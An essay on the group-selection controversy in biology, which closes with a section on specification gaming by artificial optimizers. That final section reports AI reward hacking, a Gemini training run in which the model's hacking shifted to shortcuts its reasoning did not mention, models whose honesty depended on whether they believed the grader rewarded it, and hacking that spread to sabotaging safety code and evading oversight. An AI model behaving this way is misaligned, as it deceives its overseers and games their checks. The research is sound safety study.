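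The model in the *Nature* article held up less well than the article's broader complaints. *The kin selection argument continues with those denying its importance holding firm* (2015), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, describes a test of the model by Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller. The original model assumed high relatedness throughout, so it couldn't show whether relatedness mattered. When Liao and her colleagues varied relatedness, non-breeding workers evolved more easily at higher levels. Nowak and Benjamin Allen defended the original result, and Queller's group answered them in the same issue of *PLoS Biology*.

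Part of the quarrel came from using one name for different rules. Birch and Okasha (2015), two philosophers of biology, point out that Hamilton's rule has several formulations. In the most general one, the cost and benefit are statistical averages calculated from the population, so the rule is always correct but of limited use for prediction. If the cost and benefit are fixed amounts, the rule makes firmer predictions but can fail. Critics of the second version and defenders of the first could therefore both be right.

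Supporters of inclusive fitness also argue among themselves. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits an animal with the help it receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this counts some offspring twice. If two sisters each help the other raise one extra cub, inclusive fitness credits each extra cub only to the aunt who helped, while the folk version also credits it to the mother. They say the folk version's correct predictions result from two errors that cancel out. Neither side is defending group selection.

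### Facts or bookkeeping

By the 2010s many specialists thought the two camps were describing the same process in different ways. Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) quotes Birch and Okasha's judgement that most social evolution researchers seem to accept that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent. In a 2022 essay for ProSocial World, Wilson adopts Gardner's phrase "empirically empty" for the differences between the methods, which start from the same biological assumptions. In *Master Class*, a conversation with Birch, he compares the theories to languages that he and Birch both speak.

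Not everyone accepts that group selection and inclusive fitness are equivalent. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) argues that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. Even if both methods always gave the same total evolutionary change, biologists could still disagree about what caused it.

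An Oxford University Press blog article uses Dawkins's example of grey squirrels replacing red ones. The greys succeeded because of their traits as individuals, not because of anything about the group. According to the article, some of the disagreement over group selection is about what to call a group, but it would be wrong to call the whole controversy "semantic", because disputes like this are about causes.

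How common group selection is depends on what counts as a group. In Wilson's models, a group is any set of animals that affect one another, even two insects that meet on a leaf, and by that definition group selection is common. It is much rarer if a group has to be a separate population that can die out or found others. Birch has suggested asking how closely related the interacting animals are and, separately, how sharply the population divides into groups. He would use "kin selection" where relatives interact in a continuous network and "group selection" where groups have clear boundaries, though both terms fit an ant colony.

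Biologists also differ in whether they track the number of individuals with a trait or the number of groups. Martins and Nomura found 56 studies mainly about which entities selection acts on. Of these, 25 counted individuals, 25 counted groups and 6 counted both. Testing Wynne-Edwards's theory requires counting groups, because he thought better-regulated populations started new ones. Evidence that an animal does better in a cooperative group doesn't show that such groups start more groups.

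At least one disagreement is about history. Shavit and Millstein (2008), in *Group Selection Is Dead! Long Live Group Selection*, note that E. O. Wilson and Dawkins called their models interchangeable but disagreed about how insects evolved workers that don't breed. Biologists can test explanations of this history by reconstructing how the insects' ancestors behaved. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues compared 267 species of ants, bees and wasps and concluded that in every lineage they could reconstruct, females mated with only one male when such workers first evolved. The first workers would then have been raising full sisters and brothers, which suggests that close kinship helped cause colony life. This kinship also made colonies differ genetically from one another, so a supporter of multilevel selection can accept the finding too.

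*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a 2016 review, says that various laboratory and field studies have shown responses to group selection, but that whether group selection produces adaptations of the group remains highly controversial. For example, selection between herds may change a herd without making it work like a single animal. The dispute over group adaptations is the one that matters most for Yudkowsky's essays.

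Gardner and Alan Grafen argued in 2009 that selection builds a group into such a unit only if its members are genetically identical or something prevents them from competing. Honeybees come close to the second condition because workers destroy eggs laid by other workers. Foxes in a valley meet neither condition. The principle D. S. Wilson calls Williams' Rule is less strict but also rules out most collections of animals.

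### Human beings

Group selection is most controversial as an explanation of human behaviour. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) argues that if people had evolved to sacrifice themselves for their groups, self-sacrifice should be as spontaneous as hunger or parental love. If people instead evolved to benefit themselves and their relatives, a man should accept near-certain death for his group only when others force, pay or deceive him.

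Pinker thinks history supports the second prediction. Raiders in tribal societies prefer ambushes that carry little risk to themselves. Early states relied on slavery and brutal punishment, and later armies relied on conscription and the threat of execution for desertion. Soldiers who die willingly tend to do it for a few comrades they think of as brothers.

This is good evidence against an instinct for suicidal loyalty, but it doesn't rule out milder forms of group selection. In the models, group selection can favour small sacrifices with large benefits, but not a readiness to die. A willingness to fight for one's group could also depend on circumstances, as hunger does.

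Some of Pinker's evidence also supports a different conclusion. He cites a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd of the Turkana, herders in East Africa whose warriors sometimes desert or hang back. Pinker infers that men avoid deadly risks unless others shame or beat them. Mathew and Boyd emphasized that this punishment let several hundred men, often strangers, fight together without a central government. Yudkowsky had already exempted such enforcement from his argument.

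Supporters of group selection also cite laboratory games. Suppose four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a shared pot, then divides it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps his money, he gets $25 and the others get $15. Contributions usually dwindle over repeated rounds. But if players can pay to fine those who hold back, many do, even when they are anonymous and will never meet the same people again. Some researchers see this spending as a sacrifice for the group.

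John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist who commented on Pinker's essay, had helped develop another explanation. In 2011, he, Andrew Delton and their colleagues pointed out that our ancestors could rarely be certain they would never meet someone again. If a lasting partnership is worth five times what a person gives up to help a stranger, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above 20 percent. Someone who is 70 percent sure they won't meet the stranger again should therefore still help. People who evolved to make such bets might behave generously in a laboratory even after the experimenter tells them that nobody will know. This explains generosity better than it explains paying to punish, though Pinker argues that a concern for reputation can account for much of that too.

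The theory of cultural group selection avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require genes for self-sacrifice. Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that customs and institutions spread when the societies that have them grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Newcomers often adopt local customs, so migration reduces cultural differences between societies more slowly than genetic ones.

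In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that F_ST between neighbouring countries averages about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for cultural traits. By the condition in Yudkowsky's essay, a gene for helping one's country could then spread only if the loss to its carriers was below 0.5 percent of the benefit, whereas a custom could spread with a loss of up to 8 percent of the benefit.

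Pinker replies that cultural group selection is just history under another name. Leaders design institutions on purpose, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects. People also judge a society's success by its wealth or power, not by how many copies of itself it leaves. The Roman Empire, for example, grew by conquering its neighbours, not by producing many new empires like itself. Pinker mostly objects to calling the process natural selection, since he agrees that some institutions help societies expand. In any case, a theory about customs doesn't support the claim that grouse or foxes restrain their breeding.

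### Polls and textbooks

Nobody seems to have polled a representative sample of biologists about group selection. An online poll on controversies in evolutionary biology drew 532 respondents, about 38 percent of them faculty, 25 percent postdoctoral researchers and 31 percent graduate students. About 56 percent chose the sceptical end of a five-point scale on group selection, and the other 43.6 percent chose the middle or the more favourable end. The respondents were self-selected, and the middle answer could mean either mild support or indifference.

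Evolutionary anthropologists are friendlier to group selection. In a survey of 175 of them published in 2015, most were receptive to it, especially to cultural group selection. Liberals and conservatives differed significantly in which forces they thought had mattered in human prehistory, and so did men and women, so something besides the evidence probably influenced their answers.

Greene and colleagues examined nine widely used undergraduate textbooks on evolution and animal behaviour. All nine mention group selection, but only three use the term "multilevel selection". Of 33 passages about the controversy, 67 percent reject multilevel selection, 30 percent give it some support in theory and 9 percent fully support it, with some passages counted in more than one category. Most of the passages that favour individual selection give no reason. But about two thirds of the books' examples of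 multilevel selection present it as real, although many of those examples are imaginary.

A student who relied on these books would probably reach much the same view as Yudkowsky did in 2007. He wrote that the group selectionists lost, which is true of Wynne-Edwards and his allies. But the claim was already misleading about group selection in general, because specialists had been reviving the subject for three decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* still calls the units of selection an area of active disagreement.

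### The dispute on the LessWrong wiki

Some of Yudkowsky's readers noticed the revival. In 2010 Phil Goetz, a regular contributor to LessWrong, published a post there called "Group selection update". He also tried to change the site's wiki entry on group selection, which treated the early theory as a clear example of the dangers of anthropomorphism. One version of the entry warned that proposing group selection would make professional biologists "roll up their eyes and sigh".

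The edit history on LessWrong shows that Goetz added a signed section at the end giving a contrary view. He then made two small changes, distinguishing genetic from cultural traits and replacing "all" with "most", citing his own uncertainty. Another editor removed all three edits. Whoever made the next change offered in a note to link to Goetz's opinion but added, "I don't think it's common enough to deserve primary billing". The polls suggest that sympathy for group selection is a minority view among evolutionary biologists, but not a rare one.

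## Whether the early biologists were misled by their wishes or made an ordinary error

The weaknesses that led biologists to drop the early theory of group selection don't explain why anyone had believed it. Yudkowsky thought that Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton wanted nature to be harmonious, predicted that it would be, and only then looked for a mechanism. Or they may have made an ordinary scientific mistake because they had puzzling observations and no good theory to explain them.

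A biologist misled by wishes should mostly err towards pleasant outcomes, overlook cruel ways of reaching the same result, and keep the conclusion even after losing the support for it. A biologist who made an ordinary error should start from observations that were hard to explain, err in unpleasant directions too, and change their mind once somebody supplies the missing theory. One person can do some of each. A scientist's values are also weak evidence of wishful thinking, since a pacifist can be right about how animals fight.

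### How Wynne-Edwards reached his theory

Wynne-Edwards spent the 1930s and early 1940s at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied seabirds. His 1939 paper on the fulmar, a gull-like bird of northern seas, argued that many adults skip breeding in some years. Fulmars also lay only one egg a year and don't start breeding until they are several years old. Such slow breeding is odd if natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring. The historian Mark Borrello, in *Evolutionary Restraints* (2010), traces Wynne-Edwards's later theory of group selection to this kind of fieldwork.

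Wynne-Edwards also drew on Alexander Carr-Saunders's theory about human populations. *The Population Problem* (1922) argued that hunting and early farming societies had kept their numbers close to the best level for their land through abortion, the killing of newborn babies and long periods of sexual abstinence. Wynne-Edwards extended the idea to other animals. In the preface to his 1962 book, which the philosopher Ronnie Hawkins quotes in an essay on the controversy, he found it disturbing that humans had lost the means of limiting their population.

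Overfishing showed him why animals might need such limits. He summarized the reasoning at a New York conference in November 1966, in a paper published in the conference volume, *Genetics* (David Glass, 1968). On the Scottish island of Rhum, which has no wolves, managers could kill a sixth of about 1,500 red deer every year without shrinking the herd. Wolves could once have taken about the same share, or one deer in 2,000 on an average day. Beavers eat aspens that need perhaps 20 years, or about 7,300 days, to grow, so they should fell no more than one tree in 7,000 per day. At such rates the food always looks unlimited, so the animals would need some signal other than hunger to limit what they take.

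The arithmetic is right, but it is the same arithmetic a forester or a gamekeeper would do. Wynne-Edwards then wrote that it "seems certain" that this need is why so many animals have evolved to limit their numbers. Yudkowsky's hobbyist with the toy ecology also infers an adaptation from a need. Wynne-Edwards mentioned deer and moose that had multiplied and damaged their own food supply, usually where people had recently killed off the wolves, but he didn't treat their failure to limit themselves as a problem for his theory.

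### The theory he lacked

Wynne-Edwards was puzzled that animals low in a hierarchy give way almost without protest. He argued that an animal pursuing its own advantage should "die in a reckless bid for success" rather than accept its place, and concluded that submission must exist for the good of the group.

In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price published a model that explains why giving way can pay. Suppose two animals meet over a territory that is worth two extra young. Fighters always attack. Retreaters only display, and they leave if the other animal attacks. An animal that loses a fight is injured and has eight fewer young over the rest of its life. The average gain or loss in young from one meeting is then:

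| | Meeting a fighter | Meeting a retreater |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | −3 | +2 |
| Retreater | 0 | +1 |

When a quarter of the animals are fighters, both types gain 0.75 young per meeting. If fighters become more common than that, they injure one another so often that retreaters do better. Selection among individuals can therefore maintain a population in which most animals retreat.

Wynne-Edwards's own figures for red grouse suggest that a losing bird could gain by waiting. In a typical year, about 63 of every 100 birds alive in August had no place on the moor that autumn. About 7 of the birds with places died before the following August, and birds without places filled most of the gaps. A waiting bird therefore had roughly a one in nine chance of getting a place, which may have been better than its chances in a fight with a stronger cock.

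Kin selection was also new, and ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* counts it among the major events of the 1960s. According to Turchin, who supports the modern theory of group selection, earlier supporters went wrong by pointing out how important a trait was to the group without carefully considering what it did to the individual. He adds that finding out which effect is stronger takes some difficult mathematics.

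Wynne-Edwards had less excuse. By November 1966, Lack had been publishing on clutch size for nearly 20 years, and Maynard Smith had replied to the book two years earlier. Wynne-Edwards still told the conference that "No acceptable alternative to intergroup selection has been suggested" for social hierarchies.

Wynne-Edwards addressed Haldane's objection that genes for altruism would lose out within the group. He argued that social behaviour depends on so many interacting genes that selfish variants could not spread quickly, and that any group in which they did spread would eventually die out. Complicated inheritance can slow selection down, but he didn't estimate by how much, or how often groups die out. He accepted the theorists' view in 1978, but only for a few years.

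### What he wrote about eating the young

Yudkowsky is probably right when he says, in the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, that eating girls had not occurred to the group selectionists. But *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* makes the broader claim that they did not look for ugly outcomes of any kind, and this is wrong about Wynne-Edwards.

At the 1966 conference Wynne-Edwards used guppies to show that animals can limit their numbers without holding territories. In a tank with enough food, he said, the mechanism "consists simply of eating all the surplus young produced". In the experiment, from 1932, C. M. Breder and C. W. Coates started one tank with a single pregnant female and another with 50 fish, and both tanks ended up with nine. Wynne-Edwards also listed flour beetles first among the animals that had regulated their own numbers in experiments. He had already counted cannibalism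 among the methods of population control in his 1962 book, which has a chapter on socially induced mortality.

Wynne-Edwards relied too much on the guppies. NC State's *Fish Cannibalism Rare in Wild, Study Finds* reports that guppies eat one another in captivity but are extremely unlikely to do so in the wild. The rare cases probably come from strong competition for food. If the guppies misled him, they did so by making nature look more cannibalistic than it is.

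In his account of the grouse, birds without territories starved and carried heavy loads of parasites, and predators killed them at about seven times the rate of established birds. He told the conference that students of social behaviour see daily how "individual advantage is quite ruthlessly overridden". Yudkowsky's phrase about animals living in quiet peace with enough food for all would fit only the birds with territories.

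### How other biologists explained infanticide

In *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, Sarah Blaffer Hrdy and Glenn Hausfater give three reasons why researchers took so long to realize how common infanticide is among animals. People find it abhorrent, and early field reports, on langur monkeys and lions for example, were sketchy. Biologists also judged behaviour by what it did for the species or the group, so they saw only two explanations, that the killers were abnormal, perhaps because of crowding, or that the killing kept the population down.

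The abhorrence supports Yudkowsky's account, but the habit of thinking about groups had a different effect from the one he described. Biologists who believed in group benefits could readily explain the killing of infants as a way to prevent overcrowding, and they missed the advantage to the killer.

Langurs are the best-known case. Males from outside a troop sometimes drive out the resident male and then attack the unweaned infants. A mother that loses her infant can conceive again sooner, so the newcomer gains a chance to breed. Yukimaru Sugiyama described such attacks in the 1960s, and Hrdy proposed this explanation in 1974. Researchers at some other sites saw no such attacks and disputed the explanation.

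Reports of infanticide in mammals then increased sharply. Hrdy and Hausfater attribute the change of outlook largely to Williams, Hamilton and Robert Trivers. They also report that infanticide often becomes more common only after a population has begun to decline, too late to have caused the decline.

Some of the earlier mistakes were unflattering to animals. Researchers had thought male baboons carried infants during fights to shield themselves from attack. A later and kinder interpretation is that some of these males are protecting the infants from newcomers that would kill them.

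Views of cannibalism have a similar history. According to Jay Rosenheim, ecologists once thought it rare or aberrant but now consider it widespread and a common way for populations to regulate themselves. Wynne-Edwards was ahead of many of his colleagues on this point.

Like the other early biologists, Wynne-Edwards overlooked who benefits. A guppy that eats another guppy's young gets a meal and removes a future competitor, so individual selection can favour the habit without selection between groups. Wynne-Edwards presented it as one more way of keeping numbers down. Yudkowsky was right that he never seriously asked which way of limiting numbers would evolve most easily, but he had certainly thought of ugly ways, such as cannibalism.

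People have also killed their daughters. In nineteenth-century India, British officials found communities with so few girls that the colonial government passed a law against female infanticide in 1870. Hrdy and Hausfater say that human parents have killed infants when times were hard, when older children needed the food, or when one sex took more resources to raise or had poorer prospects.

These parents killed their own babies, usually for the sake of the family, and didn't eat them, so the plan in Yudkowsky's thought experiment is much stranger. Still, a biologist who modelled animal populations on Carr-Saunders's societies can't have found the killing of the young unthinkable.

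### Signs of wishful thinking

The best evidence of bias concerns Allee. Gregg Mitman's history of Chicago ecology, *The State of Nature* (1992), connects Allee's research to his Quaker faith and his pacifism during the First World War. Some writers had used Darwin's theory to justify war, and Allee wanted to show that cooperation was at least as natural as conflict. In 1943, he argued in *Science* that research on animal societies had lessons for human ethics.

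Allee's experiments were still sound. He found that goldfish sharing a container of water poisoned with colloidal silver lived longer than goldfish kept alone in the same amount. Together the fish gave off enough slime to remove much of the silver from the water. Every fish benefited without making a sacrifice, so the result doesn't depend on group selection. Allee also studied pecking orders in hens, which suggests he wasn't looking only for harmony.

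Allee's wishes probably influenced what he chose to study more than what he found. They show most clearly in general statements, such as the 1949 textbook's claim that living things adjust harmoniously to each other, which is too broad for an experiment on goldfish to support.

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, reached a much larger public with *On Aggression*, which appeared in English in 1966. He explained fighting by its value to the species and held that animals other than humans rarely kill their own kind in natural conditions. Later fieldwork on infanticide showed that he had made animals seem more peaceful than they are. But he also devoted a chapter to rats, which he said kill members of rival clans.

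Lorenz and Wynne-Edwards both compared people unfavorably with other animals. Lorenz portrayed humans as exceptional killers, and according to the summary of Wynne-Edwards's 1964 article in Scientific American, most animals, "unlike man", keep their numbers fairly constant. Someone worried about war or overpopulation might well want to believe that other animals had solved these problems.

One passage in Wynne-Edwards's 1962 book, also quoted by Hawkins, comes close to what Yudkowsky accused him of. He wrote that people recognize the conflict between individual and group as a moral issue, and that "the counterpart of this must exist in all social animals", a claim for which he had no evidence. He also wrote that group selection is "bound to win" such conflicts, because groups full of selfish individuals decline.

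### Values among the critics

At a scientific meeting in 1973, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether the small size of Ice Age mammals on islands was connected with resistance to extinction, since an island can hold more small animals than large ones. The speaker answered only, "are you really satisfied with a group selectionist argument like that?" Hawkins, who remembers similar scenes, uses the story to argue that biologists treated group selection as a heresy and not merely a mistake.

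Gould agreed that Wynne-Edwards's main argument was wrong. But he thought it unfair to say that Williams had demolished it, and he had never seen "a more distressing bandwagon in science" than the rush away from group selection. He blamed Williams's followers more than Williams, who knew the difficulties in his own position.

Sober and Wilson complain in *Unto Others* that a main goal of evolutionary game theory was to explain cooperation between non-relatives without group selection. The theory's developers therefore also had a preferred conclusion. That isn't necessarily a fault, because scientists often test how much a simpler theory can explain.

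Hawkins also objects to Williams calling group selection a more "onerous" principle than selection on individuals or genes, and takes the word as demeaning. Williams more likely meant that group selection carried a heavier burden of proof. Hawkins then suggests that male biologists resisted the theory because they did not want responsibility for limiting human births, but presents this as speculation and cites no letters or diaries. Yudkowsky's account of the other side often has the same weakness, because it infers people's motives from the conclusions those motives are meant to explain.

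Williams had decided that Emerson's kind of biology was unacceptable before he worked out his reply. In 1993 he published an essay titled "Mother Nature Is a Wicked Old Witch", so he may have been as drawn to a grim picture of nature as Allee was to a friendly one. *Adaptation and Natural Selection* still succeeded because of its case-by-case arguments. Its success counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that starting from a conclusion dooms an argument.

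### Experiments on seeing purpose in nature

Psychologists have tested a habit related to the one Yudkowsky described. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston published a study in which about 80 chemists, geoscientists and physicists from leading American universities judged explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some had about three seconds for each sentence, while others had no time limit.

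The hurried scientists accepted more of the false purpose-based explanations, although they still judged the control sentences accurately. Both groups of scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than students and other adults did. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so extended education in general may help as much as scientific training. The researchers concluded that people tend to explain nature in terms of purpose, and that education suppresses this tendency without removing it.

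A judgement made in three seconds is different from a theory that took years to develop, and the scientists in the study were not biologists. The experiment also didn't compare pleasant purposes with unpleasant ones. Someone who thinks that guppies eat their young to prevent overcrowding is also explaining nature by a purpose, but not a pleasant one. The results therefore support the idea that people readily see purposes in nature, which fits Wynne-Edwards well, but they don't show that people see only the purposes they would like.

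### Whether anyone could have predicted the beetles

Less than three months before Yudkowsky called the beetle result obvious in retrospect, he warned against such judgements in an essay on hindsight bias. He described an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those who were told that the British won gave it 57 percent, although Fischhoff had asked them to answer as if they did not know.

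Before Wade's 1976 report, nobody seems to have recorded a prediction of how flour beetles would respond to selection for low numbers of adults, so the early group selectionists can't be said to have predicted it wrongly. Yudkowsky made his prediction only after he knew of the experiment. Wynne-Edwards knew that guppies and other animals limit their numbers by eating their young, so he might have been more likely than most to predict cannibalism.

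Forecasts can fail even when the forecaster knows the animal and the earlier experiments. Dimond housed *Nasonia* wasps in groups of five females and selected the groups that produced the most adult offspring for each fly pupa they parasitized. He expected larger populations, as in the lines Wade selected for large populations, and a larger share of males. The sex ratio changed but the populations did not become larger, although an increase might also have seemed obvious in hindsight.

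One fair way to test Yudkowsky's claim would be to describe several selection experiments to biologists who do not know the results and ask them to predict them. If the biologists were thinking wishfully, their errors would lean towards the pleasant outcome. The experiments would need to include Muir's hens, for which the pleasant prediction was correct, because otherwise biologists who always expect the worst would seem to have good judgement.

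### A verdict on each biologist

Wynne-Edwards made a mostly ordinary error. The seabirds he studied posed a real puzzle, and he lacked the models that later explained why animals give way to rivals. But he reasoned like a manager, assuming that a population had evolved what it needed, and he held to that conclusion after good replies had appeared. Yudkowsky is right to criticize him for this, but wrong to claim that he never thought of ugly ways to limit numbers.

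Allee openly hoped that biology would support cooperation, and this probably affected both his choice of subject and his broad statements about nature. The evidence that this hope produced the particular error is weak, because the 1949 textbook passage doesn't show that he believed in restrained predators.

There is too little evidence to judge Brereton's motives. In 1962 he published both an essay on how animals might have evolved to control their populations and a laboratory study of how the confused flour beetle regulates its numbers. The beetle eats its own eggs and pupae, so he is unlikely to have found cannibalism hard to imagine. Yudkowsky offered no evidence of what Brereton wanted nature to be like.

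Lorenz, whom Yudkowsky did not name, would have been a better example of wishful thinking than any of the three. He told a wide audience that animals rarely kill their own kind, which wrongly made them seem gentler than they are. Even in his case, the sketchy field reports of the time may explain the error equally well.

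## What artificial optimizers have done with the criteria they were given

If Yudkowsky's fifth claim is right, optimizers that people build should also meet their criteria in ways nobody expected. Programmers have collected stories of this for decades, and AI companies have recently begun to measure it.

This is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward used in training, researchers also call it reward hacking.

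### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, each with a neural network that moved its joints. A program simulated gravity and friction and bred each new generation from the highest-scoring creatures, with random changes. Sims wanted creatures that could walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that he got tall, rigid creatures that moved by falling over. Some also turned somersaults, which carried them further.

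A hypothetical example shows why falling scored so well. If a tower 10 metres high tips over, its centre ends up about 5 metres from where it started, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. A creature that crawls steadily at 0.2 metres per second covers only 2 metres. A 12-metre tower would score 0.6 metres per second.

The search probably reached towers first because every small step towards one raised the score. A mutation that lengthens a block makes the creature slightly taller, so it travels slightly further when it falls. Crawling requires limbs that push against the ground and a network that moves them in the right order, and a creature with only one of these hardly moves. A person asked for a fast creature thinks of legs because they have seen animals run, and may never consider a falling tower. Yudkowsky described a very similar blind spot in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*.

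Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before he began measuring. His creatures went on to walk, swim and jump, and became some of the best-known products of the field.

### When the repair fails too

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

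Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, coped with frequent mutations. To do that, he had to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

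Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but this only partly worked because some organisms now only sometimes performed the task that sped up their copying. One that performed it half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

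An organism could pass Ofria's original test by always copying slowly or by copying slowly only when tested. The test couldn't distinguish between the two, and organisms that slowed down only for the test left more copies.

### What a collection of surprises can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes covering the work of more than 50 researchers. In one, a search had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order. Another search designed an excellent lens system, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An evolved player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won many games by placing a piece extremely far away, which made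 its opponents run out of memory trying to represent the board and crash.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 cases of systems that met the criteria they were given without doing what their designers intended. Many came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

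The two collections show that specification gaming occurs with many kinds of measure and several kinds of search. They can't show how often it occurs, because the organizers asked for surprises, and researchers whose programs worked as intended had nothing to report. Ninety stories could come from a thousand projects or from a hundred thousand. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but this compares sources of surprise and doesn't measure the share of projects that go wrong.

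Some of the surprises were welcome. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four groups, one of which consists of solutions better than the experimenters had thought possible. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place it on the same spectrum as the overturned block, except that winning at Go was what the designers wanted.

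### A penalty on what a model wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text partly to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without doing the job. In October 2026 Google disclosed the results of a training run that penalized signs of reward hacking in the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the penalty as an accident. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

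During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start the figures would be:

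| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61 percent figure overstates the decline in open hacking because it measures wording rather than shortcuts. Someone who watched only the wording would have thought that most of the hacking had stopped.

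Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such wording. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models often hack more as training goes on. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released.

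Like Wade's count of adult beetles, the penalty could fall for more than one reason. The model could give up shortcuts or stop writing about them. Shortcuts presumably still earned reward for completing the task, so a model that took them silently could keep that reward and avoid the penalty. The model was already taking some shortcuts silently when training began, just as flour beetles ate their young before Wade selected them, so training only had to make the behavior more common.

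The comparison is limited because Wade got the populations with few adults that he wanted, whatever the cause, while Google's developers wanted less hacking and in this run got a model that was harder to monitor.

### What graded models learn to aim at

A model can also score well for the wrong reason without having done anything wrong yet. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores their work) rewards. In one example, the prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

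Models may treat claims in a prompt as unreliable, so the researchers instilled the beliefs through further training. They made two copies of each model and trained them on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing lists in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured the "grader gap", which is how much more often the first copy used the compact style than the second. If the first used it in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed users' preferences instead of graders' would have a negative gap.

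They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training continued, but it stayed small when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the later version than in the early one. A model like this could do well on every test of honesty as long as it believed the tests rewarded honesty.

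To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that another group had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model that had picked up hacking less strongly. The gap therefore seems to measure something real, though the o3 results don't show how large it is in models that have also had safety training.

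In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in ways that nothing in its training had rewarded. They had given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. In 12 percent of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. The model misbehaved in these other ways much less when the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, although it still cheated.

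The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread. Training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking did serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models may have learned a habit specific to such tasks. The tasks were also built to make hacking possible, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

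### Training that carried over as hoped

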